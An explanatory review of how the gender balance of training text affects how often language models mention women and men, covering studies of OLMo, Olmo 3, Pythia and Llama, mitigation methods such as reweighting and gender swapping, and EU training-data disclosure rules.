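The balance of women and men in training text affects how often language models mention each, but the ratio in a corpus poorly predicts the ratio in the output. In the most direct experiment, a little extra training on stories about men made three models mention men more often, while training on stories about women brought the same models close to parity. The link is less clear in other results. One base model's output had a larger male majority than its corpus, a newer base model from the same developers mentioned women more often than men, and post-training increased the share of women in the output of both.

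### Three kinds of test

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Count references in a corpus and in the output of a model trained on it | Whether the two rise and fall together, for example across occupations | Some other feature of the text may produce the pattern |
| Comparison of training stages | Give the same task to copies of a model saved after each stage | When the output changes | Each stage changes many things at once |
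| Deliberate retraining | Train copies of one model on texts with different gender balances | Whether the balance causes the change | The new text is usually small and comes last |

A correlation is more informative here than in many fields, because a base model's only information about carpenters comes from the text it was trained on. If the model describes carpenters as male about as often as its corpus does, the corpus is almost certainly the source. The correlation can't show which features of the text, such as pronouns, first names or descriptions of the work, were responsible.

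A correlation across occupations also mainly tests for stereotyping. Suppose women are 10% of the carpenters, 30% of the chefs and 80% of the nurses in a corpus, and 20%, 40% and 90% in a model's stories. The correlation is perfect, even though women's share of every job is 10 percentage points higher in the stories than in the corpus. Each corpus has only one overall ratio, so testing the overall gap by correlation would require many models, each trained on a different corpus.

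### OLMo 7B and its corpus

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the Dolma corpus with OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

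The count doesn't show whether a worker is a woman or a man. For example, "The nurse thanked him" adds a male word to the total for nurses, whatever the nurse's gender. The list of occupations also includes "actor", "waiter" and "headmaster" but not "actress", "waitress" or "headmistress", which makes those jobs look more male than they are. Few of the 220 occupations have such pairs, though, so the missing female titles can't explain the overall result.

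The researchers then gave the base model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and collected 50 continuations of each under four settings for randomness. This produced about a million responses for each version of the model. They labeled a response male or female only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender, and discarded the rest.

To summarize the results, they measured how far each occupation was from an even split:

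score = |women's share − 0.5|

The score runs from 0 (equal shares) to 0.5 (only one gender). Construction jobs score 0.37 in Dolma, which means an 87% to 13% split between the genders. The score doesn't show which gender has the larger share, so it needs a second figure that does.

| Text | Average score | Average change in women's share from Dolma | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – | Mostly male |
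| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points | More male than Dolma |
| OLMo 7B SFT (trained on example answers) | 0.21 | +10.5 points | Female in some sectors, male in others |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (then trained on preferences) | 0.25 | +27.1 points | Female in most occupations |

Dolma and OLMo 7B Instruct have the same score but lean in opposite directions, so the scores alone would suggest that post-training made no difference. In architecture and engineering, the published figures imply that women's share was about 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model and 70% in Instruct. For SFT, one set of figures implies 40% and the other about half.

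Scores for whole sectors can hide large differences too. Cleaning and home maintenance scores only 0.02 in Dolma, although "homemaker", one of its four occupations, would score 0.35 by itself. Male and female jobs must have canceled out before the distance from 50% was measured. This would also explain why the overall score (0.25) is higher than the average sector score (0.20).

Part of the base model's apparent 8.5-point widening of the gap may come from a change of method, because Thaler and colleagues describe counting words in Dolma but whole responses in the output. In an invented set of ten responses, six contain two male words each, two contain two female words each, and two contain one of each. Counting words gives 14 male and 6 female, or 70% male. Counting whole responses and discarding the mixed ones, as was done for the output, gives six male and two female, or 75% male, which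 is five points higher for the same text. Applying one rule to both Dolma and the output would show how much of the widening is real.

Occupations with more female words in Dolma also got more female responses from the base model, and this correlation was strong for every kind of prompt and setting. Prompt type and setting together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. In the two tuned versions, the correlation with Dolma was only low to moderate.

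### Results that seem to contradict the link

*ROBBIE* counts pronouns in four common sources of training text and also tests whether uneven word frequencies go with biased models. For four groups of descriptive words, it compares the variation in word frequency to bias scores that Smith and colleagues had published for two chatbots.

| Group of words | Spread in frequency (ten most common words) | Bias score, DialoGPT | Bias score, BlenderBot 2.0 |
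|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 0.012 | 2.61 | 7.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.031 | 3.09 | 5.78 |
| Religion | 0.011 | 2.20 | 5.40 |
| Age | 0.047 | 2.31 | 4.28 |

The paper reports no strong relation. The correlation works out at about 0.1 for DialoGPT and −0.7 for BlenderBot, but with only four points its magnitude would have to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of significance. The chatbots were also trained on different text, so the researchers say they can't be compared directly. The spread for gender covers words such as "feminine" and "transgender" as well as "male" and "female". These results are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model trained on more "he" than "she" will write more about men.

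A more serious challenge comes from *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, which tested 28 models on sentences that give no hint of gender. Among them was Pythia, which learned from the Pile. The researchers used the Pile to score how strongly each word goes with "she" rather than "he":

word score = log(times near "she" ÷ times "she" occurs) − log(times near "he" ÷ times "he" occurs)

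The researchers chose 500 words with scores close to zero and had ChatGPT write short sentences around them. They paired each sentence with a copy that used the other pronoun, as in "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They also used WinoBias and Winogender, two older sets of sentences about occupations, and removed any sentence with a strongly gendered word. A model passed a pair if neither sentence was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

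Models passed between 9% and 41% of the pairs. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, passed 31% of the shortest new pairs. Removing sentences with gendered words raised its pass rate by less than one point on those pairs and by three to five points on the older sets. The paper suggests that the preferences may therefore not be a simple effect of the training data.

That doesn't follow from the pass rates, because the word score corrects for how common each pronoun is. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 uses of "he" and 1,000 of "she", and "garden" appears near "he" 20 times and near "she" 10 times. The score for "garden" is zero, but a model that copied these counts would make "he" twice as probable as "she" in a sentence about a garden and fail the pair. A representation gap would therefore produce low pass rates.

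The direction of the preferences is harder to explain. This table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model favored "she" minus the percentage in which it favored "he", after the strictest filtering.

| Model | New sentences (up to five words) | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 | −46 |
| Pythia 12B, duplicates removed from training text | +49 | −72 | −57 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | −72 | −67 |
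| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −65 | −42 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −63 | −54 |

Pythia favors "he" in sentences about occupations but "she" in the new everyday sentences, so the greater frequency of "he" can't alone explain its preferences. ChatGPT may have written the everyday sentences in a style associated with "she", or words that are neutral individually may be gendered in combination. The researchers looked for such patterns and found none, and six people who checked samples judged about 97% of the sentences neutral.

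So the balance of pronouns in a corpus can't predict which pronoun a model will prefer in a given sentence. This fits Izzo's finding that predictions match corpus frequencies poorly in common contexts that can continue in many ways. The overall balance could still shift the model's preference slightly toward "he" in every sentence, while other wording shifts it back in some.

The second row of the table shows that similar training runs can produce very different results, so a difference between two models is weak evidence about the gender balance of their corpora. Developers trained that version of Pythia on the Pile after removing duplicate text, and they did not intend to change how it treats gender. Yet its lead for "she" in the new sentences more than doubled. Across seven sizes of Pythia, removing duplicates changed the pass rate on those sentences by between −17 and +7 points, with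 no clear pattern.

### How post-training moves the balance

Comparing the training stages of one model avoids some of these problems, because every stage starts from the same base model. Thaler and colleagues found much higher shares of women in both tuned versions of OLMo 7B than in the base model, but part of the increase may come from the different prompts. The base model continued a sentence, while the tuned versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a [occupation]".

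SFT and Instruct received the same prompts, so the difference between them is better evidence. The average change from Dolma was 10.5 points for SFT and 27.1 for Instruct, which suggests that preference training added about 17 points to women's share.

Neither tuning dataset favors women overall. In the example answers used for SFT, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. The preference data pairs accepted answers with rejected ones, and both lean male, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training makes accepted answers more probable relative to rejected ones, so the model learns from the difference between them. If rejected answers are more male, training can push a model toward women even though most of its training text mentions men more. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by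 training on pairs with equal imbalance.

Gadhia and colleagues examined more stages in a newer model, the version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and a second language model judged from names, pronouns and descriptions whether each worker was a woman or a man. Each stage produced 2,400 stories. Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman were:

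- 2.31 times as high after training on example answers (95% range 1.72 to 3.11)
- 2.77 times as high after training on preferences (1.65 to 4.65)
- 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers (2.14 to 4.62)

An odds ratio of 2.31 means that the number of women divided by the number of men is 2.31 times as high, not that there are 2.31 times as many women. The effect on women's share depends on their share in the base model, as these invented starting points show.

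| Women in the base model's stories | After example answers | After preferences | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

There is strong evidence that post-training as a whole raised women's share, but the evidence is weaker for the later stages because their ranges overlap widely. The largest step, from the base model to the first tuned version, coincided with a small change in the prompt, from "I am thinking of someone" to "Think of someone". The rest of the wording was nearly identical, so the prompt change is less of a problem here than in the study of OLMo 7B.

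The word count of the instruction data can't explain the first step alone. The data has only 7.7% more female words than male ones, so a model that matched this balance exactly would lower the share of women in any occupation where the base model already exceeded 52%. Most of the data's mentions of the occupations are male, so they don't explain the step either.

But the classifier that judged those mentions read only the users' messages. Instruction training normally teaches a model to write the answers, so the gender of workers in the answers would be more informative. A small set of stories and character sketches could also matter more for this task than millions of exchanges about code or arithmetic. A total for the whole dataset would not show that set separately.

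Stereotypes remained despite the increase. Across all stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. OLMo 7B Instruct shows the same pattern, making women the majority in most occupations but only about a quarter of construction workers.

A model can write more stories about women and still vary them less than its stories about men. In a separate test, Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender and measured how much the content differed from story to story. Post-training increased this variety for men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women, it increased by 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and showed no clear increase over the base model after the later ones. The difference between men and women largely disappeared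 when the model chose the gender itself.

A 2025 thesis by Konstantina Timoleon, cited by Gadhia and colleagues, found a similar lean in several commercial and open models, which invented more women than would be expected from Swiss labor statistics. Anyone who tests only a finished assistant could therefore conclude that its pretraining corpus mentions women more often than men, when the corpus may mention men far more often.

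### Why the two base models differ

The base model of OLMo 7B gave most occupations a lower share of women than US labor statistics do. The base model of Olmo 3 gave a higher share than the statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked before choosing their 15. Post-training can't explain this difference between the studies, because both results come from base models.

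| | OLMo 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Dolma | Dolma 3 Mix |
| Prompt for the base model | A short opening, such as "The [occupation] works" | A description of a planned story, with an offer to fill in "name, gender, ethnicity" |
| How researchers identified gender | Word lists, discarding mixed responses | A language model that also considers names |
| Women's share compared with the workforce | Lower in most occupations | Higher in nearly all |

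The corpora are an obvious possible cause, because Dolma 3 has a different mix of sources and different filters from Dolma. But without a count of how often Dolma 3 mentions women and men, nobody can tell whether the balance shifted in the right direction, or by enough, to explain the change.

The prompts are at least as likely a cause. "The carpenter works" could begin almost any web page. A prompt that lists gender and ethnicity among the details to invent, and asks about the worker's aspirations and challenges, is more like the start of a magazine profile or a writing exercise, and such text may well feature more women. Wording also mattered a great deal for OLMo 7B, which was trained on the same corpus throughout but favored "she" in the new neutral sentences and "he" in the sentences from WinoBias and Winogender.

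The ways of identifying gender could also contribute. A story about a woman who mentions her husband contains words of both genders, so Thaler and colleagues would have discarded it. If models mention family more often when they write about women, as *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* found in Wikipedia biographies, this rule would remove more stories about women than about men. The classifier for Olmo 3 would keep such a story, but it also makes mistakes. On stories whose gender the prompt had stated, it was right 90.5% of the time, chose the wrong gender 5.5% of the time and gave no gender for the rest.

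Running both sets of prompts on both base models, and identifying gender the same way in each, would separate these explanations. If the two models gave similar results, the original difference would have come from the tests. If Olmo 3 still favored women, the next step would be to examine the corpora and the training.

### Retraining on stories about one gender

Derner and colleagues changed the training text. They had GPT-4o write some stories only about men and others only about women, in Spanish, Valencian and English. For each language they made three sets of 5,000 sentences, with male-to-female ratios of roughly 100:1, 1:1 and 1:100. Stories were typically 40 or 50 sentences long, so each set contained the equivalent of only about 100 to 125 stories.

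The researchers continually pretrained three open models on these sets, for fewer than 20 training steps each. The models then continued ten openings, set in places such as a parliament, a hospital and a hair salon. The researchers repeated this five times and measured the ratios in each language as they had for the corpora.

| Language and model | Before | After stories about men | After balanced stories | After stories about women |
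|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.38:1 | 3.89:1 | 2.08:1 | 1.14:1 |
| Spanish, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.81:1 | 3.77:1 | 1.90:1 | 1.14:1 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.03:1 | 4.65:1 | 1.95:1 | 1.06:1 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.21:1 | 6.63:1 | 2.82:1 | 0.98:1 |
| Valencian, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.47:1 | 4.52:1 | 2.06:1 | 1.09:1 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77:1 | 5.90:1 | 2.04:1 | 1.10:1 |
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98:1 | 2.31:1 | 1.70:1 | 1.00:1 |
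| English, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.49:1 | 1.74:1 | 1.32:1 | 1.12:1 |
| English, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.73:1 | 1.90:1 | 1.61:1 | 1.01:1 |

Across all nine rows, stories about men raised the ratio, balanced stories lowered it, and stories about women lowered it further. The largest increase, from 3.21:1 to 6.63:1, means the masculine share of words for people rose from 76% to 87%.

Some of the changes are too small to trust on their own. For Llama 3.2 in English, the ratio rose by 0.17 after the stories about men, but results from the same model typically varied by about 0.2 between runs. Each run produced only about 1,000 tokens, so a single story about a schoolgirl could noticeably change the ratio. The drops after stories about women are much larger than this variation.

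The most informative comparison is between the two one-sided sets. Both consist of stories GPT-4o wrote from prompts that differ only in the characters' genders, so the contrast between 6.63:1 and 0.98:1 is good evidence that gender made the difference. A comparison with the original model is harder to interpret because it also includes the effect of training on GPT-4o's fiction. This matters most for the balanced sets, where the researchers alternated sentences from stories about men and about women. The resulting text is disjointed, and some of the improvement could come from its style.

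After training on balanced text, the models' output was still unbalanced, with ratios from 1.32:1 to 2.82:1. The models came close to parity only after training on stories with almost no men in them. A short round of training evidently shifts a model's tendencies without replacing them. These results do not settle whether developers should use one-sided text in this way.

The experiment used nearly the easiest test possible. The models learned from stories and then wrote stories, so the results don't show whether the change would carry over to translation, medical advice or answers about history. The models also saw the new text last, which probably gave it far more influence than the same 5,000 sentences would have had among trillions of tokens. The researchers didn't report whether the effect would survive further training, including post-training.

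They checked whether the models were simply repeating the training stories by measuring how much the outputs differed from one another. This measure fell from about 0.76 to about 0.70 in Spanish and hardly changed in English. With many more training steps it fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, which is why they stopped training early. The outputs of the models trained on Spanish had therefore become somewhat more uniform, and part of these models' shift may come from imitating a narrow set of plots.

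The experiment shows that gender balance in training text can change a model's output. It is still unknown how much difference a ratio of 2:1 instead of 1:1 across a whole pretraining corpus would make. The closest evidence comes from the resampling experiment by Chan and colleagues, which concerned countries rather than women and men. A similar experiment could train small models from scratch on versions of one corpus with ratios of 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1, keeping the mix of topics and occupations the same. Each ratio would need several training runs, given how much the two versions of Pythia differed, and the tests should include questions and translations as well as stories.

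## Choosing what to do with the data

A developer who finds a representation gap can publish the count, change which texts go into the corpus, alter the texts themselves, or address the gap after pretraining. Publishing counts and checking filters take little effort and leave the texts unchanged. Swapping genders has the best experimental support, but it can put false statements into a corpus, and most of the experiments measured stereotyping rather than how often a model mentions women.

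### Publishing the counts

Muller and colleagues mainly recommend that developers report the balance of women and men alongside a system's performance scores, so that people who adopt the system know about any imbalance. Counting words in a random sample takes almost no computation compared with training a model.

Publishing a count doesn't change the model, and there is little evidence on whether it leads developers to build more balanced corpora. Publishing could also backfire if developers start choosing text to improve the count. For example, adding shopping pages full of phrases like "women's shoes" would improve a count of nouns without adding text about actual women.

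### Changing the filters

A developer can run the same count before and after each filter, then loosen or replace any filter that shifts the ratio. Looser filters let in more spam and repetition. Lucy and colleagues showed that filters remove far more text on some subjects than on others, but nobody seems to have tested how much a different set of filters would change the ratio in a finished corpus.

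Choosing whether to filter out toxic text is harder. Meta's researchers did not filter it out of Llama 2's data, partly for the reasons already given and partly because they expected a model that had seen toxic text to need fewer examples in later safety training. But they said the base model needed a good deal of safety training before anyone deployed it.

Other developers do filter their data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a classifier that removed toxic documents from the training text of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) cites studies in which such filtering made models less biased. Both sides could be right, because a filter can remove both insults aimed at women and ordinary text about women. Reading a sample of the rejected documents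 that mention women would show how much of each the filter removes.

### Reweighting the sources

Developers already decide how heavily to use each source, so they can give more weight to sources that mention women more often. Suppose a corpus has 180 male and 100 female references per million words. Four-fifths of it has 200 male and 75 female references per million, and the remaining fifth has 100 male and 200 female. Using every document in the smaller part five times would make male and female references equally common overall, but that part would then make up 56% of the training text instead of 20%.

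This requires no new text and introduces no false statements. But if the smaller part consists of romance novels and parenting blogs, the corpus will mention women more often while linking them even more closely to love and family. Reweighting within each topic would be safer, for example by using more of the science pages that mention women.

Direct evidence is hard to find. The closest is the experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which resampling the text weakened a model's preference for frequently mentioned countries.

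### Adding text about women

The amount of new text needed for parity depends on how strongly that text leans toward women:

new text, as a share of the corpus = (M − F) ÷ (f − m)

Here M and F are the male and female references per million words in the corpus, and m and f are the same rates in the new text. For the corpus above, text with 100 male and 200 female references gives (180 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 80%. Text with 50 male and 300 female references gives 80 ÷ 250, or 32%.

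The last column applies these shares to a corpus as large as the Dolma 3 Mix (5.93 trillion tokens), whose actual balance is unknown.

| Male and female references in the new text | New text to reach 1.4:1 | New text to reach 1:1 | Tokens to reach 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 67% | Impossible | – |
| 100 and 200 | 22% | 80% | 4.7 trillion |
| 50 and 300 | 11% | 32% | 1.9 trillion |

Adding balanced text can never bring the corpus to parity, because it adds as many mentions of men as of women. Halving the gap takes much less added text than closing it. Even so, all the Harvard books together have only about an eighth of the 1.9 trillion tokens in the last row, and they probably mention men more often than women.

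A developer could generate the missing text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company uses models to write training data for subjects, languages and tasks where data is scarce, though the summary doesn't mention gender. Generated text would carry over the stereotypes of the model that wrote it, and training on trillions of tokens of it could make a new model's writing more uniform.

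Some evidence suggests that more real text about women would help. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite English sentences in gender-neutral form. About 70% of the gendered sentences they took from Wikipedia were masculine, and the model made more mistakes on feminine sentences. They had already added gender-swapped sentences to offset the imbalance, and they thought more naturally occurring feminine sentences would probably improve the results. But their rule-based program, which wasn't trained on this data, also did worse on feminine sentences, because it sometimes couldn't tell whether "her" should become "their" or "them". The imbalance may therefore explain only part of the model's difficulty with feminine sentences.

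### Swapping genders in copied sentences

*Counterfactual data augmentation* means copying sentences that contain gendered words, swapping the genders in the copies and adding them to the corpus. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced the method. According to *It's All in the Name* (2019), the simplest version swaps the words in 124 gendered pairs, so a corpus that contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also gets "the man cleaned the kitchen".

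The corpus with 180 male and 100 female references would then have 280 of each for every million original words. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) describes a variant that replaces about half of the texts with swapped versions instead of adding copies. If the texts were chosen at random, the corpus would have about 140 of each.

Trhlik and colleagues provide the best test of swapping before pretraining. They used a BabyLM, a small model trained on about 100 million words of books, subtitles, speech to children and similar text. Male words were about twice as common as female ones in this corpus. They added a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger, then trained a model on it from scratch.

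The model learned some features of language more slowly at first, but with longer training it performed almost as well as one trained on the original text. Its bias scores no longer rose as they had before. When the researchers instead added copies of random sentences, performance fell by a similar amount but bias fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the swapping caused most of the reduction in bias.

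These scores show whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences to sentences that contradict the stereotype, but not whether it mentions women more often. Like the early model BERT, the model tested also fills in missing words, whereas current assistants write whole texts. Still, each experiment took just over 30 hours of computing on one graphics chip, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so a developer can try a remedy on a small model first.

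Swapping can also make a model worse at language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute this to swapped sentences being too simple or too unlike real text. They had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the sentences whose meaning the smaller model was least certain about. In tests on five small models, this reduced stereotyping more than plain swapping did and preserved language ability. However, the larger model invents the added context, and the procedure doesn't check whether the sentences are true.

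### False statements and broken grammar

The most serious damage from swapping is false statements about real people. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%) were incorrect. Most errors were mismatched pronouns, as in a sentence that called the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "she". At that rate, a million swapped sentences would include about 44,000 incorrect ones.

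Swapping names as well keeps them consistent with the pronouns but can create references to people who don't exist. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner becomes "Cynthia Geithner". The paper's method also repeats such sentences with other names from a list of 29 pairs. Readers who didn't know the original would have no reason to doubt the new version, so checking individual sentences probably misses many of these errors.

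One safeguard is to leave a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" is not changed to "King Elizabeth". However, this leaves the gap among named people in place. If half of the male and half of the female references in the corpus above concern named people, copying and swapping only the rest gives 230 male and 190 female references, or 1.21:1. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* also warns that leaving out sentences with names preserves the links between names and gender that appear in real text.

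Languages with grammatical gender need more changes. *El profesor estaba cansado* ("The teacher was tired") becomes *La profesora estaba cansada*, which changes three of the four words. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes software for Spanish, French and Italian that changes the noun and then makes the other words agree with it. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) instead describes swapping the genders in English and translating the result by machine. This method is easier to build, but a translation system that defaults to masculine forms could undo some of the swaps.

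### Rewriting in neutral forms

Software can also remove gender from a sentence. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a boy who dreams of being "a fireman when he grows up" becomes a child who dreams of being "a firefighter when they grow up".

Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (*NeuTral Rewriter*, 2021) wrote rules that replace gendered pronouns with neutral ones, choose between "them" and "their" for "her", and correct the verbs. The rules made mistakes such as turning "He's worked" into "They are worked". The researchers then trained a model on 2.3 million Reddit sentences and the versions the rules produced. On three sets of test sentences, the model's word error rate was at most 0.18%, compared with 9–14% for the original gendered sentences.

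These results show that the rewriting is accurate, but not that a model trained on the rewritten text would be more balanced. Vanmassenhove and colleagues did not apply their software to training corpora, leaving that for future work.

Rewriting male and female references as neutral at the same rate also does not change the ratio. If software rewrote half of each, the corpus above would go from 180 male and 100 female references to 90 and 50, which is still 1.8:1. Reaching parity would mean rewriting 80 of the male references and none of the female ones.

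Rewriting discards information too. "She told the engineers that she would resign" becomes "They told the engineers that they would resign", which no longer shows who is leaving. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using only sentences about one person, and warn that their model is unsuitable for unfiltered text. An optional setting in the software by Vanmassenhove and colleagues replaces "actress" with "actor" and "heroine" with "hero", which would lower the count of female words.

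Neutral rewriting is easiest to defend where the gendered word carried no real information about gender, as with a generic "he" or a masculine form that a translator added. Both programs work only in English, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that few languages have established neutral pronouns and endings.

### Finishing with a short round of training

A developer can leave the corpus unchanged and give the finished base model a short extra round of training on balanced or opposite-leaning text. Hossain and colleagues tried balanced text on two sizes of BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT. From news text they took 3,242 sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, then added a swapped copy of each. They measured bias as follows:

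1. For each sentence and occupation, take log₂(probability of "he" ÷ probability of "she").
2. Average the results over 51 test sentences for each occupation.
3. Drop the minus signs and average over all the occupations.

A score of 0 means the two pronouns are equally probable for every occupation. In the smaller BERT model, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. For a typical occupation, one pronoun had been about 2.4 times as probable as the other, and afterward it was 1.06 times as probable.

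The test was easy because it used the same 60 occupations as the training sentences. The researchers checked for damage on only one other task, judging whether film reviews were positive, and found no clear loss of accuracy. They have not yet tried the method on models that write text. For those models, the best evidence is the 5,000-sentence experiment by Derner and colleagues, in which only stories with almost no men brought the output close to parity.

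A few thousand sentences take little effort to produce and little compute to train on. But Trhlik and colleagues argue that changes made after pretraining often hide bias from simple tests without removing it. A developer should therefore test the model on unrelated tasks, and test it again after post-training.

### Leaving the corpus alone

The remaining option is to correct the output in post-training, for instance by choosing example answers and preference pairs that feature women and men more equally. This needs far less text than pretraining and leaves the historical record intact. Post-training can also shift the balance, since it raised women's share in the output of both OLMo 7B and Olmo 3.

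It can overcorrect, though, as it did with OLMo 7B Instruct, and it can leave stereotypes in place. People who build on the base model also get none of the correction.

### Should a corpus be balanced at all?

Muller and colleagues would ideally like developers to balance their datasets so that systems don't work better for one gender. Their paper is mainly about data for machine translation, including test data, where the case for balance is strongest. Sun and colleagues, for example, used equal numbers of masculine and feminine test sentences so that a program couldn't get a high score by handling only one kind well.

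The opposing view is that a pretraining corpus should record the world as people wrote about it. A model that learns from altered text may give wrong answers about who held an office or won a prize, and may understate past discrimination. If half of the nineteenth-century judges in its training text were women, a model would have little reason to conclude that the law had kept women from becoming judges. Historians who use models to study old attitudes also need the original imbalance.

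Much of this dispute is about an assumption behind gender swapping. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* holds that an unbiased model should produce the same outcome for a sentence and its swapped copy. That is reasonable for "The nurse said he was tired", where nothing depends on the nurse's gender, but wrong for a sentence about the first woman to win a prize, or about a judge in 1850, because the gender is one of the facts.

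The objection about accuracy therefore applies mainly to swapping and neutral rewriting. Adding true text about women, or giving it more weight, changes the balance without changing any sentence. Someone who objects to "Cynthia Geithner" could still support adding 10,000 more biographies of real women. Using real text is the easiest remedy to defend, but as the arithmetic shows, there may not be enough of it to reach parity.

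### What disclosure rules require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One purpose of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination.

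Developers could report the balance between women and men in two fields. One covers "demographic specificities" of the training data as a whole, but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. The other describes the pages that the developer's own software collected from the web, including their demographic characteristics. Neither field requires a count. The Commission also doesn't require the exact mix of sources, which outsiders would need to combine counts of individual sources into an overall ratio.

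The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rules applied.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four clearly labeled summaries in January 2026, none of them from the largest developers. OpenAI has since published one for GPT-6 Astra. In the field for other characteristics, OpenAI says the corpus is meant to cover a broad range of topics, places, languages and formats, but gives no information about gender.

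The summary for Apertus 1.5 doesn't mention gender balance either, although it names the model's main datasets and links to a full list. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of graded summaries, gives it a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, so a summary can earn high grades without a count of women and men. Apertus still has a large advantage over GPT-6 Astra because its developers use openly available data, in which other people can count the mentions.

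Dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany many published datasets, are usually voluntary. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), an influential questionnaire by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks whether a dataset identifies groups such as genders and, if so, how they are distributed. A developer who has never labeled gender can answer no. Many developers publish no such documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study that found model cards, the equivalent for models, for only 44% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

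### What a good published count contains

A useful count includes enough detail for readers to repeat it and compare it with other counts. The examples in this table describe an invented corpus.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What adds one to the count | Each occurrence of a pronoun, with person nouns counted separately |
| Word list | Every word, and how the count treats ambiguous ones | He, him, his, himself; she, her, hers, herself |
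| Denominator | The total behind each rate or percentage | All 100 million words in the sample, including documents with no match |
| Sample | The version of the corpus, the stage of processing and how the documents were chosen | 200,000 random documents from the final English mix, after filtering and weighting |
| Error | The range from resampling whole documents, and the results of a check by hand | 1.80:1, with a 95% range of 1.74:1 to 1.86:1; 490 of 500 matches correct |
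| Baseline | The expected balance, and the reason for choosing it | Equal numbers, because the text is about people in general |

Publishing the raw numbers, here 900,000 male and 500,000 female pronouns, lets readers calculate other measures and catch mistakes. Separate results for each language and major source show where a gap comes from, which a developer needs to know before changing filters or weights. The EU form also describes training data as it is after processing, so a developer could put the same count in the form's field for other characteristics.
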